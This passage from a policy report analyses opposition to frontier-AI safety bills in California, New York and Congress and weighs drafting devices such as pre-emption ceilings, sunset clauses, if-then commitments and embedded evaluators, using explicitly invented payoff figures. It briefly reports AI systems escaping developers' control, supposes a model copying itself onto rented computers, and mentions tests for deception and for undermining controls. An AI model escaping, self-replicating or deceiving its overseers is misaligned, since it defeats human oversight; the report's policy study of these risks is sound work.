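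## The record of opposition to early AI safeguards

American lawmakers have argued since 2023 over a first law for *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems. Their bills differ in how much they would cost developers and how much power they would shift, so comparing them offers a rough test of whether fear of later rules drives the opposition. All comparisons with the economists' models in this section are inferences.

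### What each explanation predicts

People may oppose a safeguard for at least four other reasons. It may cost too much, add to a set of conflicting state rules, or slow American companies in their competition with China. Opponents may also doubt that it would make anyone safer.

Slippery-slope blocking makes three predictions that these rivals, for the most part, don't share:

1. Opponents fight harder than the cost of compliance would justify.
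2. Power-shifting provisions, such as a new regulator, authority to write further rules or a right to sue, meet more resistance than duties that cost just as much.
3. Resistance falls once a bill includes a ceiling on later rules.

| Explanation | Opposition out of proportion to compliance cost | Extra resistance to power-shifting provisions | Less resistance once there is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
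| Fear of a slide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct cost | No | No | No |
| Conflicting state rules | Yes, if other states may follow | Only to state regulators | Only if the ceiling binds the states |
| Competition with China | Yes, if the rules cause delay | Only if the regulator could cause delay | Not if the first law already causes delay |
| Doubt that the rules would help | Yes | Only if opponents distrust the regulator | No |

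The third prediction has to be tested carefully in the United States, where the usual ceiling is *pre-emption*, a federal law that overrides state ones. Pre-emption reassures people who fear stricter state laws, but it also appeals to a company that just wants a single set of rules. Support for a limit on what the federal regulator itself may do later is better evidence, because such a limit does nothing to reconcile state rules.

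### California's two bills

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law exactly one year after the veto. The table compares the two bills, drawing on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) for the first and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the second.

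| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Mainly cost or power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Cost |
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol, plus a duty to take reasonable care | Published framework, with no set standard | Cost |
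| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Cost |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty | Cost |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Both |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Cost |
| Largest penalties | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million | Cost |
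| Changing the coverage | An agency resets the computing threshold every year | A department advises the legislature | Power |
| New oversight body | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None | Power |
| Local rules | No comparable clause | Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models | Power (a ceiling) |

The largest penalties under SB 1047 for a model that cost $100 million in computing would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The largest penalty under SB 53 is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in the top tier.

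SB 53 therefore imposes lower costs and grants less power. It also met less opposition, but because it differs in both respects, comparing the two bills can't show whether opponents objected more to the costs or to the powers.

SB 1047 gives a cleaner test because it limited how far the agency could extend the law. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but a newly trained model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to be covered. Only the legislature could change that amount, apart from an adjustment for inflation, so the agency could not have reached a start-up that trained its own model for $20 million. This limit should calm people who fear an expanding agency, yet several of the bill's main opponents opposed it to the end. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government.

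### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill targeted models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large system. He wanted evidence-based rules that could "keep pace with the technology itself".

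Newsom's complaint that the bill adapted too little is nearly the opposite of a slippery-slope argument. A governor who feared a slide would have complained about the board or the yearly rule-making, but Newsom mentioned the board without criticising it. His letter is consistent with sincere doubt that the rules would help, along with some concern about harm to innovation.

However, his stated reasons don't fully explain what he did next. He had criticised a threshold based on computing, then signed a law that uses the same one. That law no longer included the strict standards, the ban on risky releases, the large penalties or the board. He may have objected to any of these more than his letter suggests.

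Business groups gave similar reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said that SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation". A year later it opposed the much lighter SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. People who say they favour regulation but oppose each bill may fear where the first one would lead, or they may claim to favour it only out of politeness.

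### What opponents asked for

The changes that opponents win during bargaining reveal more than their speeches do. The state Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37–0. In July 2025, Wiener expanded the bill using recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The final Senate vote was 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

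Between the expansion and that vote, the legislature narrowed the bill again. The Assembly committee lists 13 changes it made to answer opponents. Eleven reduce developers' duties, the range of developers covered, or the consequences of noncompliance. The other two concern who makes later rules. One removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers, and the other barred local regulation.

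If opponents had mainly feared a slide, more of the list would probably be about power. The count is crude, because a single clause on rule-making can matter more than ten exemptions. The audit requirement, which would have begun in 2030, is hard to classify because audits cost money but also produce independent findings that someone could later use to argue for stricter rules.

Even after these concessions, two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, and three others would accept it only with further amendments. The committee warned that some might not have had time to update their positions. But it also called the bill "very light-touch", and a company that already publishes a safety document with each new model can use it to meet the bill's reporting requirement for that model. The remaining opposition looks out of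 proportion to the direct cost, which fits the first prediction. However, an association that expected 20 other states to pass their own versions would have behaved the same way.

### A company that changed its mind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shifted its position on SB 1047. The original bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certificates and issue standards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. Assembly amendments would also have let the division redefine which models the law covered from 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

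In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature dropped the division and limited penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred. The legislature did much of this in August, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Anthropic's change of position is the closest AI parallel to the House of Lords in 1884, which gave way once it had a guarantee about the next step. It is a weaker case because the amendments reduced the company's legal exposure as well as the regulator's power, and because the final bill Anthropic accepted still shifted a good deal of power through a board and yearly rule-making. In 2025 Anthropic backed SB 53 outright.

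The theory predicts that a firm will try to block a modest law only if it expects the law to lead to stricter ones and would lose from them, so a firm's support for a modest law doesn't refute it. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, already published most of what the law requires, so the law demanded little new work from it while putting the same duties on its competitors. But support from companies like Anthropic is evidence against the broader claim that the AI industry as a whole rejects modest rules for fear of strict ones.

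### New York and Europe

Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53 with similar bills in New York and Michigan and found that state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency after the veto. New York's bill, the RAISE Act, required large developers to publish safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

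New York cut the penalties by 90% but still set up a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of this deal while calling for a federal law, which would not be expected if companies feared a regulator's power more than the cost of penalties.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes much further. It gives the European Commission an AI Office to supervise the most capable models, and lets the Commission change the computing threshold for the strictest duties without new legislation. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused, saying the code went well beyond the Act.

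The Act was already in force and the signatories expected easier treatment from the AI Office, so signing such a code doesn't show that a company accepted the regulator. Meta's complaint that officials were stretching a law after its passage is closer to a slippery-slope argument. The European case mainly shows that most companies will work with a powerful regulator once they can no longer prevent one.

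### Pre-emption as a ceiling

The longest fight has been over whether states may regulate AI at all. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote the plan so that states would have to comply to get federal broadband money. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

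The moratorium was a limit on later rules with no first reform attached. Its supporters clearly cared about later rules, but they weren't rejecting a safeguard they would otherwise have liked, so the episode isn't an example of blocking.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal duties for frontier developers and, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, blocked state laws for three years. With the invented payoffs of the three-state example, a three-year ceiling satisfies an elite only if its annual β is below about 0.69. A ten-year ceiling would satisfy an elite with a β of just under 0.9.

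The draft's duties resembled those in the laws that California and New York had passed in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that they were broader in one respect, because an event could count as a critical incident without causing actual harm. Safety advocates objected to the draft's pre-emption of state laws. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of pre-emption. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) argued for fixing the draft rather than dropping it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk but opposed it because of pre-emption, ArcaMax reported.

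Like the ruler, these advocates liked the content of the first law but opposed it because of its effect on later laws. However, they feared that it would block further laws rather than lead to them. Part of the harm would also have been immediate, since the draft could have overridden three existing state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A limit on further regulation can therefore win over people who fear later laws but lose the support of people who want them.

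### A bill that lost its ceiling

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists six sponsors, three of them Republicans. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

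By December Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she was still talking to Obernolte, but that he had not formally signed on to the new version, which had no Republican backer. The bill lost its Republican support when it lost the ceiling on state laws, which matches the third prediction.

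The July version also suggests why they left. It already let the government suspend the development or release of a dangerous model, and it set standards for the independent evaluators who would test models. Three Republicans had accepted this powerful federal regulator so long as the states stayed out, but people who feared a slide in general should have worried about it too. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that their stated aim was to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, which fits their behaviour. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise argues that a federal law is worthwhile only if it replaces the patchwork, which he calls "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

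Most federal AI bills stall regardless of their content. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. So the lack of a federal law is weak evidence that anyone blocked one.

### Anthropic's draft

The clearest sign of fear about later federal rules comes from Anthropic, which has backed modest laws. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have required outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk and overridden state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

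Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill also limited the regulator's power. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. To stop a dangerous model, it would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Only Congress could make the rules stricter.

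A company that wanted only a single national rulebook didn't need these limits. They make sense for a company that accepts certain duties now but doesn't trust whoever will have the power to add more, which is the commitment problem. Hashim similarly suggests that the company wanted to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch" that had already targeted it. That would be a fear of arbitrary enforcement more than of gradually stricter rules. The two fears are hard to tell apart in a legal text because the same limits guard against both.

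Critics replied that the ceiling would be harmful. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said that the bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a dangerous model. Anthropic promised to revise the bill within days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs said that the language on pre-emption was "not precise enough".

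### Opponents who argue from later steps

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the same draft from the other direction. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). This comes close to saying that the first step would be acceptable if it were final.

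However, the slope that Sacks describes doesn't depend on a shift in power. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years (the figures are invented). More companies would then cross the threshold even if no official changed it. A minimum training cost in dollars, like the one in SB 1047, would prevent this, and so would a compute threshold that rises over time.

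Wider rules could do harm, because lawyers, testers and record-keeping cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.4 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million and 10 per cent from a start-up that earns $20 million. If rules written for the large developer spread to the start-up, they would protect incumbents from competition. There would then be fewer new medicines and tools, and Chinese developers would face weaker rivals. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), whose venture capital firm invests in many start-ups, called bad government policy the greatest threat to such companies.

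Supporters of safeguards can answer that the bills exempt start-ups and that a catastrophe would do far more harm than the paperwork. The strength of the first answer depends on how likely the exemption is to survive, which is what the two sides disagree about.

In November 2026, President Trump also accepted a small step and rejected a large one. Early in the month he said that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In neither remark did he claim that guardrails would lead to robust regulation. The remarks fit the explanation based on competition with China better than one based on fear of later steps.

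### Money against future rules

In August 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future started with $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) described the committee's aim as defeating candidates who favour stricter regulation. The committee's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That November it named Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target.

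One hundred million dollars is a reasonable price for influence over future laws, even though it looks far out of proportion to the cost of the laws now at issue, being 100 times the largest penalty under SB 53. If donors expected strict rules to cost them $10 billion (again, an invented figure), they would break even by lowering the chance of such rules by one percentage point.

The donors' concern about the future doesn't make them blockers, because someone who dislikes strict rules will pay to keep advocates of such rules out of office whether or not a modest law would make the rules more likely. Targeting Bores is somewhat more specific evidence of blocking, since it punishes the sponsor of a modest law, but he had also become a leading advocate of going further.

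The same firms also pushed for pre-emption of state AI laws. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical account of the firm's investments, credits the firm with successfully pushing for an executive order against those laws. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

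Some of the industry's own statements seem to support regulation rather than block it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, and a licensing agency would shift about as much power as a law can. In September 2026 Senator Adam Schiff wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A company gives up nothing by endorsing regulation in general, so these statements deserve as much skepticism as a lobbyist's warnings of disaster.

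### Did stronger proposals follow?

Anyone who opposed SB 53 for fear of what would follow can cite a bill that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. It would limit how much computing power the five fastest-moving AI companies may devote to *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Under SB 53, that office only receives reports. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package announced the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. The shutdown plans resemble a duty in the vetoed SB 1047.

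Within 15 months of SB 53, a modest law, officials were proposing to turn an office that collects reports into one that sets limits. An opponent who feared a slippery slope would have predicted this. But the proposal isn't law, and SB 53 did little to create the majority that would have to pass it. California's legislators didn't owe their seats to SB 53, and Bonta was already Attorney General. Reports collected under SB 53 may have helped inform them, but in the summer of 2026 AI systems also escaped their developers' control in a series of incidents, and employees of AI companies issued public warnings.

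Federal politics provides a useful comparison because three strong proposals were made even though Congress had passed no first law that could have started a slippery slope. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
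|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

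In the calculation about climate policy, whether an opponent should block a first law depended on how much it raised the risk of a second. If demands for AI licensing can appear in Washington without any earlier federal statute, a modest first law may raise that risk only slightly, and opponents would then gain little by blocking it.

Opponents had the audit clause removed from SB 53 in 2025. The clause would have taken effect in 2030, but in early December 2026 a White House task force on AI told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month.

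The SAFE AI Act is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the theory. It shifts the most power and has no ceiling. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", which an opponent who fears later rules could read as a threat. Yet it is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who praised it for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards. That same feature had apparently driven other Republicans away from the FRONTIER Act.

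### How far the explanations come apart

Direct cost explains most of the changes that opponents won in California and much of the calm that followed SB 53. It can't explain the fight over pre-emption, because the parties broadly agreed on the duties and argued about who could add to them. The wish for a single rulebook explains most of that fight, including why the three Republicans accepted a strong federal regulator. Distrust of those who would later hold power is the best available explanation for the limits that Anthropic tried to place on the Commerce Department.

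Fear of a slippery slope therefore seems to be a real motive, stronger in some companies and investors than in others, but probably not the main reason that early safeguards have failed or shrunk. This conclusion is tentative because lawmakers nearly always changed the safeguards' costs and the powers they granted in the same round of amendments, and because the people involved had reasons to hide their motives. Opponents who fear a slippery slope may prefer to talk about innovation, and some who mainly dislike the expense may choose to warn of a slippery slope instead.

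Internal documents would be better evidence of why companies oppose safeguards than more public letters. The most useful would be a memo that found the cost of a bill's duties acceptable but recommended opposing the bill because of the regulator. No such memo appears to be public. Negotiations over the federal bills, once they begin, may provide the next best evidence if a company offers to accept the SAFE AI Act's evaluators in exchange for deleting the power to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to accept that power in exchange for cheaper evaluations.

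## Ordering AI safeguards so that the first is not blocked

The drafter of an AI safety bill rarely knows for certain why opponents dislike it. Some seem to fear later rules, while others object to the cost or want a single national rulebook. The drafter can still decide which provisions come first and what limits to attach to them. The devices that might have reassured the ruler all have rough counterparts in AI policy. The economists didn't design them for that purpose, so what follows about how they would work in AI policy is inference.

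### Four versions of one law

Suppose an AI developer earns 6 a year with no law, 8 under a law that makes every developer publish its safety tests, and 2 under a law that requires a government licence for each powerful model. The payoffs and probabilities are invented. The developer gains from the disclosure law because it already publishes its tests and its rivals don't. Its β is 0.9, and licensing is permanent once adopted.

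Let q be the chance each year that disclosure gives way to licensing. The law's average yearly value to the developer, weighted by β, is

v = (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2q) / (1 − 0.9(1 − q)).

If the law also sets up an agency that can press for stricter rules, q might be 20 per cent. The law is then worth 1.16/0.28 = 4.14 to the developer, which fights it. Without the agency, licensing would need a new campaign in the legislature. If that lowers q to 5 per cent, the law is worth 0.89/0.145 = 6.14, and the developer lets it pass.

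The drafter could instead keep the agency and add a ceiling that rules out licensing for T years, after which the 20 per cent risk begins. The law is then worth

(1 − 0.9ᵀ) × 8 + 0.9ᵀ × 4.14.

Five years gives 5.72, which is not quite enough, and seven years gives 6.16.

| Version of the law | Worth to the developer | Result | Chance of licensing within 5, 10 and 20 years, if the law passes |
|---|---|---|---|
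| Agency, no ceiling | 4.14 | Blocked | 67%, 89%, 99% |
| No agency | 6.14 | Passes | 23%, 40%, 64% |
| Agency, five-year ceiling | 5.72 | Blocked | 0%, 67%, 96% |
| Agency, seven-year ceiling | 6.16 | Passes | 0%, 49%, 95% |

The developer is almost indifferent between the two versions that pass, but the choice should matter to people who want licensing. The version without an agency is more likely to have led to licensing by any given year up to the ninth, and the version with an agency is more likely to have done so from the tenth year on. Anyone who wants licensing and expects dangerous systems within five years should therefore prefer the version without an agency.

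The developer's choice also depends on what it expects to happen if it defeats the law. If it thinks licensing would have a 10 per cent chance of being introduced each year even then, the formula from the discussion of climate policy implies that it would accept the agency with no ceiling.

### Disclosure before a regulator

California's SB 53 resembles the version without an agency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this ordering in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wanted "limited rules while we learn whether or not there is evidence" for stronger ones, and warned that overreach would cause a backlash. Disclosure laws would supply some of that evidence.

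Starting with disclosure reassures developers that already publish their tests and legislators who doubt that the danger is real. But nobody has promised that disclosure will be the last step. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right approach in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now wanted compulsory testing, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, with the government able to block or reverse a model's release. By November he was also proposing speed limits on AI that improves itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

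A rival who read the three essays could reasonably conclude that disclosure was the first stage of a longer plan. But SB 53 didn't give Amodei any power to carry out that plan. In June, he justified going further by citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which would have alarmed people with or without a disclosure law. Disclosure alone probably keeps q low, but no drafter can guarantee that it will stay at zero.

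SB 53 would not let the state stop a company from releasing a model after publishing a frightening test result. Disclosure also helps only if someone reads the results and can act on them in time. Amodei worried in June that even the stronger steps then under discussion were at least a year behind the technology.

### A ceiling with an end date

The three-year ceiling in the Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill of June 2026, would be too short for the developer in the example to accept the law. A law with an agency and a three-year ceiling is worth 5.19 to the developer if the yearly risk of licensing is 20 per cent after the ceiling ends, and the developer would accept it only if that risk were about 9 per cent or less. A short ceiling can still work if something else also lowers the later risk, such as denying the agency power to write rules.

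The draft's ceiling applied to the states. It would have reassured a company that feared the California legislature, but a company that feared a federal licensing agency would need a limit on Congress or on the agency itself. A limit on the agency is easy to write, but Congress can't bind a later Congress. Still, repealing the limit early would usually take 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

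The people who want stronger rules also need reason to believe that the ceiling will end, since companies that have benefited from it for seven years will ask for seven more. Because passing anything in Congress is difficult, the ceiling is more likely to end if it lapses unless Congress renews it than if it stays until Congress finds that conditions have changed.

A ceiling can also take effect before the safeguards that were meant to make it acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a framework proposed by OpenAI, found that the framework specified pre-emption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of it depended on. A bill could avoid this by delaying the ceiling until the assessors are at work. Companies would then have a reason to help set them up quickly,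 rather than benefiting from the ceiling while the assessors wait for funding.

### Stricter duties written in advance

Holden Karnofsky set out another approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An *if-then commitment* specifies a capability and the precautions a developer must have in place if a model acquires it. If necessary, the developer delays deployment until those precautions are in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The developer would have to tighten its security, restrict how people use the model, and monitor it in real time.

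These commitments can appeal to people who disagree about the danger, without either side having to persuade the other. In the example, suppose a law creates no agency and sets no ceiling, but requires licensing as soon as a model passes a specified test. A sceptical developer puts the chance of this at 5 per cent a year, so it values the law at 6.14 and accepts it. A worried legislator puts the chance at 20 per cent and accepts the law because licensing will probably come soon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which has since been updated, credits Karnofsky with making the same point without the arithmetic, and with the idea that voluntary commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation.

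The bargain was easier to strike in 2024 than it is now, because it depends on the developer thinking that models are far from passing the test. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out having crossed a threshold. If a model is about to meet the trigger, the law amounts to licensing with a short delay, and a developer who knows this will judge it that way. The drafter would have to find a capability where people still disagree about how soon models will reach it, or settle for a milder consequence than licensing.

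How credible a commitment is depends on who can rewrite it. Companies wrote the early ones themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the laboratories also define the risks and choose the tests, and that no outside body could object when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, a change that observers considered a weakening. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to the paper on China, the company cited collective action problems, roughly that one company gains little by stopping alone.

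That excuse would be much weaker if a law imposed the same trigger on every developer. SB 53 goes only part of the way. It requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, but lets them change it if they publish a justification within 30 days. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that states gain the power to harmonise, verify and enforce the companies' own commitments.

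Enforcement brings back part of the developer's original fear of giving an agency power, because somebody has to decide whether a model has passed the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks rise continuously while thresholds divide them at a point. Near that point, the tester's judgement decides whether the strict duties apply. The legislature could write the test into the law, but AI tests go out of date quickly. It might do better to specify the procedure for choosing a test and let developers appeal against the result.

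Critics also doubt that people will honour triggers once they are met. The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since met or nearly met those conditions, and no pause followed. Nobody had committed to a pause in 2020, so this wasn't a broken promise, but it is a useful warning that a capability that seems frightening in advance can look ordinary by the time it arrives.

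A list of triggers also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Amodei gave this as one reason for preferring transparency in 2023 and 2024, when a law written too early might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the main risks.

### Letting the law lapse

The end date in the Great American AI Act applied to the limit on state laws. Putting one on the regulator instead would have quite different results. Suppose from the second year the agency again has a 20 per cent chance each year of introducing licensing, but the whole law, including any licences, lapses after five years. The developer then averages 6.22 a year over the five years, more than the 6 it gets with no law, so it accepts. With a six-year term, the average falls to 5.94 and the developer refuses.

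For anyone worried about the next few years, this is much better than the seven-year ceiling. Licensing has a 59 per cent chance of being in force by the fifth year, when the ceiling would still rule it out. But the protection may disappear just when it has become necessary.

A sunset clause makes a developer less likely to oppose a safeguard only if the developer believes that the law will lapse. In 2001, the US Congress put an end date of 2005 on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A developer who remembers this will want a guarantee on renewal, such as a supermajority requirement. Congress can't easily give that guarantee, since a later majority can change the voting rules.

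A partial substitute is to have the agency's staff and budget expire too, so that its supporters have to find the money again as well as the votes. That makes renewal less likely, but good inspectors may not want to join an agency that could close in five years.

### Seats and vetoes

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given one of the nine seats on its Board of Frontier Models to someone from the AI industry and another to someone from the open-source community, whose members publish models for others to modify. Those two members could have objected early and learned what the others were planning, but they could not have stopped a decision on their own. A developer that distrusted the other seven members would want a veto, or at least a rule requiring seven votes to tighten the rules.

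A veto would reassure large developers far more than it would reassure start-ups that fear the rules will later cover them, because the large firms' representative might approve rules that burden smaller competitors. Giving the industry's seat to a small developer would solve this problem, but it would do little to reassure a large developer that fears licensing.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 in effect gave a veto to the federal courts instead. A judge is a more credible guardian than a board that the next governor can fill with new members. But a court takes time to hear evidence, and a model that is already copying itself to other computers would keep spreading while the court deliberated. A compromise would let the regulator act at once and give the court a few days to overturn the order, so that any delay would hurt the company's sales instead of public safety.

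### A package ready for a crisis

The last option is to write strong rules in advance and wait for an event that makes them too politically damaging to refuse. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and many of its provisions came from proposals that had circulated for years. If officials adopt whatever is ready after a crisis, it helps to have good rules already drafted.

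*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes the preparation this takes. Planners would imagine a scenario, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. The paper reports finding no existing resource that systematically matches a wide range of AI scenarios to the capabilities they require. This planning shifts no power before a crisis, so companies have little reason to block it.

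A prepared package relies on the crisis to make refusing worse for those who fear strict rules, as the risk of revolution did for the elite. It doesn't ease their fears. A company that expects this has a reason to support a modest law now, in the hope of making the crisis and the harsher rules less likely. Companies might also try to shape the package while nobody is paying attention to it.

Waiting for an accident before passing the package means that people get hurt first. The harm from some AI accidents might be limited and instructive, but a bad enough accident could leave nobody able to pass the package. A frightened legislature may also keep emergency powers that it no longer needs, which is a reason to give this package in particular a firm end date.

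### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. It also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. These arrangements are probably the clearest AI example of a first step that barely changes who holds power.

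Anthropic's evaluators came first. In October, the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

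OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which six people examined whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

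| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to what OpenAI and Apollo agreed for the task |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Non-public information | Confidential information, on request, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether their findings depended heavily on redacted material | How redactions and refusals affected their conclusions |

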